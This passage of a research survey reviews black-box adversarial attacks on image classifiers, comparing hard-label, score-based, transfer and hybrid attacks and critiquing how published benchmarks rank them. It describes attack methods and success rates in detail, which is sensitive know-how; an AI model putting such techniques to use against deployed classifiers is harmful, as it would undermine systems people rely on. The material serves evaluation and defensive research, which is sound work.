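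The experiment is good evidence that top-k attacks were underdeveloped in 2023. More information cannot make the best possible attack worse, so SignFlip's lead must come from how the other two attacks use the score. The experiment does not show that scores are useless. At 10,000 queries, the best possible top-k success rate must lie between the 20% for hard labels and the near-perfect rate for full scores, and the experiment tested only k = 1, which gives the attacker the least information of any top-k setting.

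Using the desired label's score could also improve SignFlip, by letting it reject flips that lower the score. Without the score, it has to accept these flips as long as the label holds. Suya and colleagues mention combining hard-label attacks with the available score as a possible improvement, but say this was not straightforward in their preliminary experiments.

### Hard-label attacks in 2026

*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on targeted hard-label attacks. Its attack also searches over signs, but it represents a perturbation as a single size r multiplied by a pattern of plus and minus ones. It has to find a pattern that makes the classifier output the desired class at some r, and then reduce r.

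To find one, GuidedRay takes a reference image of the desired class and rotates it, crops it, changes its colours or adds noise. It keeps only the sign of the difference between each colour value in the result and the original's. It then uses one query to test a point in the direction these signs give. If the target returns the desired label, the attack uses a binary search to find a smaller perturbation that still works. It then reverses the signs in ever smaller blocks and keeps each reversal that allows a smaller perturbation, a method it takes from an earlier attack, RayS.

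Finding a suitable pattern is hard because keeping only the signs discards most of the reference image. On ImageNet, only 10.1% of patterns made from an image of the desired class reached that class at any size, compared with 0.5% of patterns made from unrelated images. SignFlip avoids this difficulty because it starts from the reference image itself, which already has the desired label.

Yuan and colleagues tested 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset. The success rates below are for targeted attacks within 5,000 queries. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

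| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 | CIFAR-100, ε = 0.03 | ImageNet, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidedRay | 81.0% | 30.4% | 40.2% |
| Bounce | 69.5% | 26.1% | 29.0% |
| HopSkipJump | 51.8% | 16.6% | 35.5% |
| Tangent | 51.0% | 15.5% | 33.3% |
| RayS | 38.9% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Sign-OPT | 8.0% | 1.3% | 6.1% |

GuidedRay comes first on all three datasets, but Bounce comes second on CIFAR and HopSkipJump comes second on ImageNet. RayS was at a disadvantage because it was the only attack without a reference image. Yuan and colleagues report that GuidedRay still led clearly in an additional test where RayS started from the same image.

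The table omits SignFlip, an obvious baseline for an attack of this kind because it searches over signs, uses the same norm and has a targeted version. One of the attacks in the table may well be stronger than SignFlip, but the results do not show whether GuidedRay is the best targeted hard-label attack.

The ImageNet result is also hard to compare with the 20% reported by Suya and colleagues. An ε of 0.2 allows each colour value to change by 51 out of 255, four times the 0.05 that Ilyas and colleagues used for the original top-k attack. Any image that GuidedRay fools within the smaller limit would also count as a success under the larger one, so 40.2% is an upper limit on what the same runs could have achieved at 0.05. However, GuidedRay was limited to 5,000 queries, and allowing more would presumably raise its success rate. Targeted hard-label attacks on ImageNet were therefore still far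 from reliable in 2026, but these two numbers can't be used to measure the change since 2023.

In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse why searching over signs works. They prove that, with enough queries, such attacks can approach the sign of the true gradient, which a white-box attacker uses. Blind guessing would be impractical. Under a favourable assumption about one constant, their formula for a 32 by 32 pixel image guarantees an even chance of finding a pattern with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the gradient after about 15 trillion random patterns.

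Practical attacks need far fewer queries because neighbouring pixels often require the same sign, so the attacker can flip the signs of whole blocks at once. The attacker also doesn't need to get every sign right. Liu and colleagues cite earlier results in which correct signs for the 20% to 30% of colour values with the largest gradients gave success rates above 70%.

Liu and colleagues' attack, DPAttack, takes its first pattern from the frequencies in the clean image, which requires no queries, and keeps connected regions of the pattern together when it flips signs. They build on RayS and on ADBA, which they call the state of the art for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks. ADBA uses fewer queries by testing two candidate patterns at the same size, so it does not have to measure exactly how small a perturbation each one allows. Liu and colleagues report that DPAttack succeeds more often than existing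 hard-label attacks, especially with few queries. But they define the task as untargeted, so their results do not show how close targeted hard-label attacks now come to full-score ones.

### Full scores and the missing middle

Square Attack remains hard to beat when the target returns its full scores. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) introduces an attack called RIBA and compares it with Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images. RIBA trains a small model during the attack to predict which perturbations will lower the true label's score relative to the others. Against Inception-v3, with an ε of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, untargeted Square Attack succeeded on 99.6% of the images and RIBA on 99.2%.

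Against ViT-B/16, a transformer, RIBA had a success rate of 100% and Square Attack 99.9%. RIBA used fewer queries at the median (79 versus 102) but more on average (311 versus 204). Krone and colleagues suggest that Square Attack's initial pattern, designed for convolutional networks, is less effective on transformers.

The only baselines on ImageNet were Square Attack and SimBA, another random search that uses scores. The dominance rule would also require comparison with the best untargeted hard-label attacks, though these would be unlikely to change the ranking by success rate, since Square Attack's is already above 99%. The comparison is weak evidence about the gap between feedback levels, because the attacks are untargeted and the true label's score is the easiest one to see.

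Krone and colleagues divide black-box attacks into those that receive only the final decision and those that receive the scores of all classes. Similarly, Liu and colleagues distinguish attacks that use confidence scores from those that use only the top label. Neither scheme has a separate category for top-k feedback, and GuidedRay, DPAttack and RIBA each use either full scores or only the final decision. They are stronger baselines for a new top-k attack to beat, but their results don't show how much access to a few scores helps an attacker.

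Yuan and colleagues also found that GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet within 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% to 77.4% when they gave it 30 reference images of the desired class instead of one. With one reference image, it beat HopSkipJump by less than five percentage points. The number of reference images an attacker has can therefore matter much more than the choice between two hard-label attacks.

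## How much depends on the attacker's data and surrogate models?

A transfer attack depends on the attacker's own data and models even more than a query-based attack does, because the attacker cannot query the target. Most published tests favor the attacker, because the surrogate and the target are usually both trained on ImageNet.

### Why shared training data helps

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of images at which its top label switches. A transfer attack pushes an image across the surrogate's boundary, but the image fools the target only if it also crosses the target's boundary. Suya and colleagues therefore attribute success to how similar the relevant boundaries are and how well the attack finds changes that also work on other models.

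A rough calculation shows how much similarity an attack needs. Let g be the gradient of the target's margin, and suppose the attacker changes every colour value by ε. If the margin behaves like a linear function over this distance, then

change in margin ≈ −ε · (2a − 1) · ‖g‖₁

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g, and a is the share of that sum for which the attacker chose the sign that lowers the margin. A white-box attacker gets every sign right, so a = 1. With random signs, a is about 0.5 and the attack has almost no effect. If a surrogate raises a to 0.55, the attack has a tenth of the white-box effect, so an image that a white-box attacker could break with a change of 1/255 would need a change of 10/255. Raising a from 0.55 to 0.60 would halve that to 5/255. Real networks are not linear over such distances, but the formula shows why a slightly better surrogate can make a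 large difference.

Two networks trained on the same labelled photographs have to separate the same examples and can use the same patterns, including ones that people don't notice. Their decision boundaries can therefore be similar even if their architectures differ.

Evaluations still commonly give attackers this advantage. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues generates its adversarial images on ResNet-50 by default and tests them on an ImageNet-compatible dataset. In the transfer experiments of Suya and colleagues, the surrogates are DenseNet-121, Inception-v4, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and the ordinary targets are DenseNet-201, Inception-v3, ResNet-101 and VGG-19, so each of these targets shares an architecture family with a surrogate.

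### Fewer shared photographs and classes

*Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) varied how much the attacker's data and classes overlapped with the victim's. One of its examples is a hospital system that rates pain from facial expressions. A patient who wanted to fool it could collect suitable photographs but probably wouldn't know which labels the hospital uses.

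They gave the surrogate and the target the same architecture. Each network learned half of a dataset's classes from half of its training images, so the amount of data stayed constant. They varied how many classes the networks shared and what percentage of the images in those classes they had in common. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), a form of the iterative gradient-sign attack, with 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.3 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, nearly five times the common 16/255. They measured success as the drop in the target's accuracy on test images from the shared classes, averaged over five runs.

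| Dataset | Correlation of success with shared classes | Correlation of success with shared photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

A positive correlation means success tended to rise with the overlap. Sharing more photographs clearly helped on the two datasets with 100 classes, but on CIFAR-10 success tended to fall as more were shared. Sharing more classes helped on three datasets and hurt on CIFAR-100. The pattern was also uneven within datasets. On Mini-ImageNet, success reached 35% when the networks shared half their classes and 75% of the photographs, higher than for any neighbouring combination. Richards and colleagues say they cannot explain these results.

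The correlations show the direction of the trend but not how much success an attacker loses. The experiment is also narrow, because the attacker's and target's photographs come from the same dataset. Under Suya and colleagues' definition, an attacker with the same classes but none of the same photographs would still have complete overlap. The results for CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet therefore suggest that having the same photographs helps even when the source is identical. Shared classes are a better model of a real mismatch, but their effect was weak or negative on these two datasets.

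Success also varied more between runs when the networks shared fewer classes. The way success was measured may explain part of this, because two shared CIFAR-100 classes provide only 200 test images and the random choice of classes can easily change the result. An attacker with one attempt still has to plan for this uncertainty.

Richards and colleagues designed masked PGD to make the perturbation depend less on any one of the surrogate's classes. An ordinary attack might turn a picture of one dog breed into another breed that the surrogate recognises, which doesn't help if the target has no such class. Masked PGD hides a random selection of the surrogate's class outputs, computes a step, repeats this with new selections, and averages the results.

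With this attack, the number of shared classes made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, but success rose steadily as more photographs were shared. An attacker could therefore test the worst case, with few shared classes and no shared photographs, and use the result as a lower bound on success. However, this bound rests only on a pattern observed in experiments where both networks had the same architecture and source of images. Masked PGD also requires a lot of computation. Its 250 iterations with 100 masks each come to 25,000 gradient computations per image (the paper gives 250,000), and the masked experiments took about 3,700 hours on graphics processors.

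### A surrogate from another dataset

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, tested a larger mismatch. Their attacker has ImageNet and a model trained on it, but knows nothing about the target's data or classes and cannot query it. The attack, BIA, trains a generator, a network that turns a clean image into an adversarial one in a single pass. The generator learns to minimise

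cos( h(x′), h(x) )

where x is a clean image, x′ is its adversarial version, and h is the output of a middle layer of the surrogate. The cosine is 1 if the two outputs point in the same direction, so training teaches the generator to disrupt what the layer detects. Middle layers tend to detect general features that other networks also use, whereas the last layer deals with ImageNet's particular classes.

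The table gives each target's accuracy after the attack, with VGG-16 as the surrogate and an ε of 10/255. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. CDA is an earlier generator attack, and SVHN is a dataset of house numbers.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 74.3% | 77.6% | 96.0% |
| PGD | 79.6% | 48.0% | 74.3% | 94.7% |
| CDA | 66.4% | 32.4% | 72.9% | 92.2% |
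| BIA | 57.4% | 22.5% | 69.5% | 90.4% |
| BIA with random normalisation | 52.8% | 20.8% | 67.6% | 88.0% |

Random normalisation randomly changes the brightness and contrast of the training images to imitate other datasets. Even with this addition, the SVHN classifier's accuracy fell by only eight percentage points. BIA worked much better on three datasets of bird species, car models and aircraft types, where the basic version reduced average accuracy from 90.9% to 51.1%. A variant that gives more weight to important parts of the image reduced it to 40.7%, while PGD reduced it only to 84.3%.

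An attacker without matching data can therefore do considerable damage, but needs an attack designed for this situation. The results do not show how much the mismatch weakens the attack, because measuring this would also require a surrogate trained on each target's own dataset. The overlap is not exactly zero either. Zhang and colleagues describe ImageNet as containing most of the common categories in real life, and Suya and colleagues list BIA under both no overlap and partial overlap.

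Architecture still matters when the datasets differ. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) introduces dSVA, an attack that trains its generator on features from vision transformers. The paper calls the joint version of dSVA the most robust overall across datasets, but reports that BIA with a VGG-19 surrogate did better on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the targets had VGG-like architectures. BIA's own results fit the explanation that similar architectures help. A VGG-16 surrogate left the CIFAR-10 target with 57.4% accuracy, compared with 72.0% for a DenseNet-169 surrogate, but DenseNet-169 did better against SVHN.

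Researchers have since adopted the bird, car and aircraft datasets as a standard test. *AIM* (2025) also uses them, and notes that earlier methods tested only whether attacks transfer between architectures. *NAT* (2025) reports that its attack reduces average accuracy to 40.9%, compared with 50.9% for BIA. NAT's figure falls to 18.0% with 10 attempts per image and to 12.4% with 40. But the 50.9% closely matches the basic version of BIA, and the stronger variant had already reached 40.7% in 2022, so NAT may not be an improvement on it with one attempt per image.

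*Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to targeted attacks. The attacker supplies a picture of the desired class, and the generator imitates its features without the target model's list of classes. The paper describes targeted attacks across datasets as new, but the survey by Suya and colleagues lists 2021 work by Inkawhich and colleagues on targeted attacks between models that share no labels.

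### Twenty images or none

In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) studied an attacker who has at most 20 images of the right kind. They call this setting "no-box" because the attacker can't query the target model and has no model trained on a large dataset.

An ordinary classifier trained on 20 images memorises them and learns little that transfers. Li and colleagues instead train an auto-encoder, a network that takes an image and produces another image. They choose one image from each of two classes as that class's prototype, then train the network to turn every image into the prototype of its class. The network must learn to tell the classes apart to do this, and a whole image gives it more to learn from than a single label. The attack then changes an image so that the network's output moves away from the correct prototype and towards the wrong one.

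They tested 5,000 ImageNet images on eight targets, whose average accuracy without an attack was 87.6%. The table gives the average accuracy that remained.

| Surrogate | Training images | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.3% | 81.6% |
| Ordinary auto-encoder | 20 | 57.8% | 65.1% |
| Prototype auto-encoder, 20 pairs of prototypes | 20 | 31.3% | 43.1% |
| Pretrained ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 36.3% | 39.2% |

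With the larger budget, the prototype attack, which uses 20 images, appears to do better than the attack using a network pretrained on 1.2 million, but it does worse with the smaller budget. Both budgets exceed the usual 16/255 (0.063), and the prototype attack weakened much faster as ε fell, so the pretrained network would probably lead by more at 16/255.

The two attacks also used different steps, not just different surrogates. Li and colleagues ran 200 gradient-sign steps on the auto-encoder, then 100 steps of the intermediate-level attack (ILA), which strengthens an adversarial image's effect on a middle layer. For the pretrained network they describe only 300 gradient-sign steps. ILA can improve transfer considerably, so the pretrained network might well have come out ahead at both budgets if both attacks had used the same steps. The comparison among surrogates trained on 20 images is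 more convincing, since the prototype method leads the ordinary classifier by 50 points at ε = 0.1.

Some attacks need no data. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports an average success rate of 98.13% on ten ImageNet models for an attack that uses no surrogate or training. Suya and colleagues describe the method as frequency manipulation, and it is the only attack in their survey that succeeds without queries, data or a pretrained model. By the same logic as the dominance rule, it is a valid baseline for every untargeted transfer attack at the same ε, and a transfer attack that doesn't beat it gains nothing from its surrogate.

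### When the surrogate matters more than the attack

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, kept existing attacks and changed how long the surrogate trained. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, saved a copy every epoch (one pass through the training data), and built adversarial images on many of these copies. In a test between two ResNet18 networks, images built on copies from about epochs 20 to 40 transferred best. The copy normally used, which has the lowest error on held-out images, came after 80 to 89 epochs.

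The table shows the remaining accuracy averaged over five separately trained targets, with ResNet18 as the surrogate and an ε of 0.05. I-FGSM is the basic iterative gradient-sign attack. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step also follows the direction of earlier steps. TAP pushes the image's middle-layer features away from the original's.

| Attack | Fully trained surrogate | Undertrained surrogate |
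|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 25.2% | 3.1% |
| TAP | 23.6% | 14.0% |
| MI-FGSM | 18.6% | 3.0% |
| MI-FGSM with ILA | 12.1% | 3.4% |
| I-FGSM with ILA | 11.6% | 3.3% |

Replacing the weakest attack with the strongest on the fully trained surrogate lowers the remaining accuracy by about 14 points, while keeping the weakest attack and undertraining the surrogate lowers it by 22. Undertraining also changes how the attacks rank. I-FGSM is last on the fully trained surrogate but almost level with the best on the undertrained one, where ILA no longer helps.

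Miller and Vosoughi attribute this to the shape of the surrogate's loss. Late in training, a network fits details of its training images, and its loss develops many small peaks. An attack can get stuck on a peak that other networks don't have. A copy saved earlier in training has a smoother loss, and its gradient is more similar to other networks' gradients.

The best copy was chosen by testing many of them on the targets, which biases the results somewhat towards undertraining. The gap on CIFAR-10 is too large for this to be the main cause, and the best copy was nearly the same for every target, so an attacker could choose it using other local models. On ImageNet the gains were smaller and less reliable. With MI-FGSM, undertraining a DenseNet121 surrogate reduced a ResNet18 target's accuracy under attack from 17.1% to 5.3%, but an undertrained MobileNetV2 surrogate was slightly worse than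 the fully trained one against three of five targets.

The choice between fully trained surrogates also mattered on ImageNet. The same MI-FGSM attack reduced DenseNet121's accuracy to 15.1% with ResNet18 as the surrogate, but only to 29.6% with MobileNetV2. A new attack can therefore look much stronger than an old one just because it was tested with a better surrogate.

Suya and colleagues now list early stopping, along with training on adversarial images, among the established ways to refine a surrogate, and cite later work by Zhang, Cho and colleagues (2021). An attacker who downloads a finished network usually can't use early stopping, because the owner rarely publishes the intermediate copies. It is mainly an option for attackers with enough data to train their own surrogates.

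### From too little data to plenty

Researchers rarely measure how an attack's success changes with the amount of data the attacker has. Suya and colleagues therefore ask for an ablation that varies only this amount, from insufficient to sufficient. Attacks designed for insufficient data and attacks designed for sufficient data should both be tested at every amount.

For example, an evaluator could fix the target, test images and ε, and give the attacker 2, 20, 200 and so on up to a million images. At each size, the evaluator would run the prototype method, an ordinary surrogate classifier and a trained generator, using the same final attack on each surrogate where possible. An attack that uses no data would give a constant baseline. The curves would show how much data the attacker needs before an ordinary classifier becomes the better choice, and which attacks stop improving with more data.

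Li and colleagues' results cover only the ends of such a curve. An ordinary classifier trained on 20 images is nearly useless as a surrogate, while a ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million is strong. The crossover could be at a few hundred images or at 100,000. They varied the number of images for their own methods and found that the prototype attack worked reasonably well with only two and improved with more. Auto-encoders that learned by restoring rotated or shuffled images seemed to do better with fewer images, which Li and colleagues attribute to a fixed limit on training steps. An evaluator would therefore have to train each method for long enough at every dataset size, or insufficient training could be mistaken for a limit of the method.

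### Surrogates and data from the target itself

An attacker who lacks a surrogate model, or the data to train one, could obtain it by querying the target. In model extraction, the attacker sends many images to the target, records its outputs, and trains a local copy on them to use as the surrogate. In model inversion, the attacker uses the outputs to reconstruct images that resemble the target's training data, then trains a surrogate on those images.

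Suya and colleagues expect extraction to be easier for adversarial attacks than for stealing a model, because the copy only has to share the target's weaknesses, not agree with it on every image. Images reconstructed through inversion don't have to look meaningful either. For attackers without data, they point to methods in which a generator produces the queries and is trained alongside the copy. They suggest training this generator on public models first, which might reduce the number of queries to the target. An attacker could also alternate between extraction and inversion, repeatedly using the copy to reconstruct better images and then training it further on them.

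They did not test any of these combinations, and they note that earlier methods of training surrogates from a target's answers fail on complex image classification. They also cite DisGUIDE, an extraction method that needs at least 4 million queries even for models trained on the small images of CIFAR-10. Those queries would cost at least $6,000 at the older price of $1.50 per 1,000 for Google's service.

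The attacker needs to extract the copy only once and can then use it for any number of images. In the experiment with four surrogates described earlier, the hybrid attack used 2,200 fewer queries per image than the Square Attack. If an extracted copy were equally useful, the attacker would need to attack about 1,800 images to make up for the 4 million queries used to extract it.

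## Which published claims fell when comparisons were made equal?

The saving of 2,200 queries per image comes from an experiment that reversed a published ranking. In 2020, a new attack with four surrogate models appeared to beat Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack four surrogates too, and it needed less than a tenth as many queries as the new attack. Later benchmarks have cast doubt on many other rankings of hybrid and transfer attacks.

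### Four surrogates against none

Many query-based attacks test random changes to the image. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, observed that most random changes barely affect a classifier's scores, so the attacker learns little from each query. They proposed output diversified sampling (ODS), which uses a surrogate to find changes that move the scores in varied ways:

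v = ∇( w · z(x) ) / ‖∇( w · z(x) )‖₂

Here z(x) is the surrogate's list of raw class scores, and w is a list of random weights between −1 and 1, one per class. If w is 0.8 for "dog" and −0.5 for "cat", then v is a change to the image that tends to raise the surrogate's score for "dog" and lower its score for "cat". Drawing new weights gives a different v. With VGG-19 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, ODS perturbations spread the target's scores about ten times as far apart as random noise did.

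ODS can replace the random noise in many attacks. Tashiro and colleagues applied it to the random gradient-free method (RGF), which estimates the target's gradient much as NES does. The combined attack, ODS-RGF, uses the surrogates to choose directions and then measures the target's response along them.

They tested it on 300 ImageNet images, with ResNet-50 as the target and VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2 as the surrogates. The first two rows below give their results for targeted attacks with an ε of 0.05 and a limit of 60,000 queries. The third row is the baseline that Suya and colleagues added, which they call Hybrid-Square.

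| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 0 | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 4 | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | 4 | 100% | 117 |

The averages appear to leave out the images on which an attack failed, so the first two rows alone are not enough to conclude that ODS-RGF halves the number of queries with only a small drop in success. In another test by Tashiro and colleagues, plain RGF succeeded on 25% of the images within 10,000 queries and had an average of 2,971. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries would have raised that average to at least 7,500.

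With a 97.7% success rate, ODS-RGF failed on seven of the 300 images. If each failure used all 60,000 queries, the average over all images is about 2,600 queries, more than Square Attack's 2,317. An attacker could avoid many of the queries on failed images by giving up sooner, but the comparison was already close before anyone improved the baseline.

ODS-RGF's lead over Square Attack also depended on the attack's goal and the norm. For untargeted attacks under the ℓ∞ norm, Square Attack averaged 60 queries and ODS-RGF averaged 78, both with 100% success. Tashiro and colleagues call the two attacks comparable under this norm and suggest that RGF loses some of its advantage because it keeps only the sign of the estimated gradient. ODS-RGF's lead was much larger under the ℓ₂ norm, where its targeted attacks averaged 1,285 queries with 99.0% success, compared with 11,647 queries and 96.7% success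 for Square Attack.

### Trying the transferred images first

Hybrid-Square first sends the target an image built on the surrogates, and runs Square Attack only if that image fails. The idea comes from Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, which appeared before ODS-RGF. They tested three ways to combine surrogates with queries:

1. Start the query-based attack from an image that failed to transfer, since it may already be closer to the desired class than the original.
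2. Retrain the surrogates on the target's answers, so that later images transfer better.
3. Use the surrogates' gradients to guide the estimate of the target's gradient.

Only the first was generally useful. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, it cut the average number of queries against ordinary targets by more than 75% compared with the best query-based attacks tested.

The gradients of surrogate and target were almost perpendicular, so there was no evidence for the third idea. ODS-RGF nevertheless benefits from surrogate gradients. The two findings are compatible, because a random direction in an image with 150,528 colour values typically has a cosine of only about 0.003 with the target's gradient. A surrogate direction with a cosine of 0.03 would still be almost perpendicular to that gradient, but its cosine would be ten times as large as a random direction's.

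The average for Hybrid-Square indicates roughly how many images transferred. Suppose that a share t of the images succeeds on the first query and that Square Attack needs q further queries for each of the others. The average is then

1 + (1 − t) · q

With q = 2,317, an average of 117 requires t to be about 95%. This figure is illustrative, because the images that fail to transfer are unlikely to be typical. If they needed twice as many Square Attack queries as the average image, t would be 97.5%. If starting from the failed images halved the number of queries Square Attack needed, t would be 90%.

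Any of these rates would be high for targeted attacks. In separate transfer tests by Suya and colleagues, the strongest targeted attack reached about 85% on DenseNet-201, with a larger budget of 16/255. They say the Hybrid-Square experiment follows the setup of Tashiro and colleagues, but they refer to their own general description of transfer experiments for how they built the images. That description gives a default budget of 16/255 and lists ResNet-50 as a surrogate. If they had kept these defaults, the target would have been one of the surrogates, and nearly every image would have succeeded. Their published code should show which models and budget they used.

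Hybrid-Square would stay ahead of ODS-RGF as long as more than about 46% of the images transferred. With t at 85%, the same formula gives an average of 349 queries, less than a third of the 1,242 for ODS-RGF. In the ImageNet experiments of *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, however, only 3.4% of targeted images transferred from an ensemble of surrogates. At that rate, Hybrid-Square would average about 2,240 queries and save almost no queries. The baseline became strong mainly because transfer attacks had improved since those 2019 experiments, which did not use momentum or random changes to the input, both of which make images transfer better.

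### What remains of ODS

Suya and colleagues say their result overturns the claims for ODS-RGF. It does overturn the ranking, since an attacker with those four surrogates should not choose ODS-RGF on its own. But Tashiro and colleagues listed the number of surrogates beside every result and described Square Attack as the state of the art when surrogates are not allowed. Readers could see that the two attackers had different resources, but not how well Square Attack would do with the same surrogates.

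Hybrid-Square also tries a transferred image first, which ODS-RGF did not do in this test but could. If 95% of the images transferred and ODS-RGF needed its usual 1,242 queries for each of the rest, the combination would average about 63 queries, compared with 117 for Hybrid-Square. This estimate again assumes that the remaining images are typical, and ODS-RGF might still fail on a few of them. The table therefore shows how much the transferred images help, but not whether Square Attack or ODS-RGF works better on the images that fail to transfer.

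In a different comparison, Tashiro and colleagues did pair ODS-RGF with SI-NI-DIM, then a leading transfer attack. They found the combination comparable to TREMBA, which they considered the best attack that uses surrogates, but they did not give Square Attack the same start.

The ODS paper's fairest test compares ODS-RGF with P-RGF, which also adds surrogate gradients to RGF. Both attacks used ResNet-34 as the only surrogate and had a limit of 10,000 queries. For targeted attacks under the ℓ∞ norm, ODS-RGF succeeded on 92.0% of the images and P-RGF on 65.3%, and ODS-RGF needed fewer queries per success (985 versus 2,123). This result shows that ODS makes better use of a surrogate's gradient than P-RGF does, and Hybrid-Square does not affect it.

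ODS may be most useful when the surrogates don't match the target. Tashiro and colleagues trained five small surrogates on 100 ImageNet classes that did not appear in the attack. They used these to choose directions for the Boundary Attack, a hard-label method that moves a misclassified image towards the original in random steps. The table shows the median ℓ₂ size of the perturbation after 10,000 queries, so smaller is better.

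| Hard-label attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 4.30 | 27.05 |
| HopSkipJump | 1.79 | 18.25 |
| Boundary Attack with ODS, unrelated classes | 0.98 | 8.39 |
| Boundary Attack with ODS, full surrogates | 0.57 | 3.76 |

Even with the mismatched surrogates, the perturbation was roughly half the size of HopSkipJump's. An ordinary targeted transfer attack would have trouble with these surrogates because they have no output for the desired class. ODS needs only varied directions, so the surrogate and the target don't have to share labels. But the two attacks without ODS again had no surrogates, so a fairer test would give HopSkipJump the same five models.

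### Are the extra queries necessary?

Some hybrid attacks build an image on a group of surrogates, query the target, and use the response to adjust the next image. Their reported success rates are high after only a few queries, but the evaluations lack an even simpler baseline, which is to use the same surrogates without learning from the queries.

BASES is a clear example. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, assign each surrogate a weight and look for the image that minimises the weighted sum of their losses:

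x*(w) = argmin Σ wᵢ · L( fᵢ(x), t )

The search stays within ε of the original. Here fᵢ is the i-th surrogate, t is the desired label, and the weights wᵢ are at least zero and add up to one. The attack works as follows:

1. Give all surrogates equal weights, build an image, and send it to the target.
2. If the image fails, choose one surrogate, build one image with its weight slightly raised and another with its weight slightly lowered, and send both.
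3. Keep whichever weights gave the lower loss on the target, and repeat with another surrogate.

The method needs few queries because an attacker with 20 surrogates adjusts only 20 weights, instead of every colour value in the image. Cai and colleagues report that targeted attacks succeed on more than 90% of images with about three queries on average, and untargeted attacks on more than 99% with one or two. They say earlier leading methods need at least 30 times as many queries.

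The first image in BASES is an ordinary transfer attack on a group of surrogates, because the target has not yet influenced how the surrogates are weighted. Success on the first query therefore does not depend on the search. If successful untargeted attacks take 1.5 queries on average, at least half of them must succeed on the first query, because every later success takes at least two.

The average for targeted attacks is harder to interpret. An average of three queries could mean that every attack succeeds on the third query, or that three quarters succeed on the first and the rest take nine. The search is responsible for all the successes in the first case but only a quarter of them in the second. An evaluator needs the success rate at the first query to tell these cases apart.

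Even that comparison could overstate the benefit of the search. BASES appears to build each later image from the perturbation it has already found, so later images receive more optimisation on the surrogates than the first. Some of them might have succeeded with equal weights and extra local steps. A baseline without queries should therefore get as much local computation as the full attack.

Cai and colleagues argue that the search is necessary because an image that fools every surrogate can still fail on an unfamiliar target. This is true of individual images, but it doesn't show that adjusting weights works better than using a stronger local attack.

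*TransferBench*, a benchmark by Brau, Pintor and colleagues, tests whether attacks of this kind benefit from their queries. The project's website lists it as accepted by the NeurIPS conference in September 2025. It divides such attacks into a local attack on the surrogates and a refinement step that uses the target's answers. The benchmark covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (the website gives 16), and the targets include robust models. The surrogates have similar architectures in some settings and different ones in others. All attacks have the same query limits, and the baselines include methods that don't learn from queries.

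*TransferBench* reports that existing methods do not generalise to the harder settings and that refinement with queries brings "little to no benefit". It attributes the earlier, more favourable results to overly optimistic assumptions about surrogates and targets. In BASES, for example, Cai and colleagues took their models from a public library of 56 ImageNet classifiers, and their targets included VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50. A group of 20 models from such a library can easily contain a close relative of each target. The equal-weight image may then work immediately, or the search may only need to put more weight on that relative. If the attacker has no similar model, there may be no weights that work.

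The finding seems to conflict with Hybrid-Square, which needs queries to reach 100% success, but BASES and Square Attack use queries differently. BASES uses a handful to choose among images that its surrogates can produce, while Square Attack can use thousands on one difficult image and doesn't depend on the surrogates. *TransferBench* is evidence only against the way BASES uses queries. According to its website, it measures the average number of queries per success. This leaves out queries used in failed attacks, so readers need its success rates to interpret its efficiency results.

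### Transfer attacks under shared settings

Papers that propose pure transfer attacks can also use weak baselines, or surrogates and targets that favour the new method. Several groups have therefore rerun many published attacks in a single setting.

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) introduces TA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 30 attacks, and concludes that some methods should be evaluated more reasonably and thoroughly. The benchmark also compares different surrogate and target models, and combinations of input changes and optimisers. Testing combinations matters because a new technique may help on its own but add nothing to an attack that already uses a similar one.

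The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues is larger and gives direct evidence that some rankings do not hold when attacks are compared equally. They ran more than 100 attacks, most of them with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the same ε, images and targets.

VMI-FGSM is one of the older attacks in their gradient-based group. It extends MI-FGSM, the attack with momentum, by also measuring the gradient at random points near the current image. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, it adds

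V(x) = E[ ∇L(x′) ] − ∇L(x)

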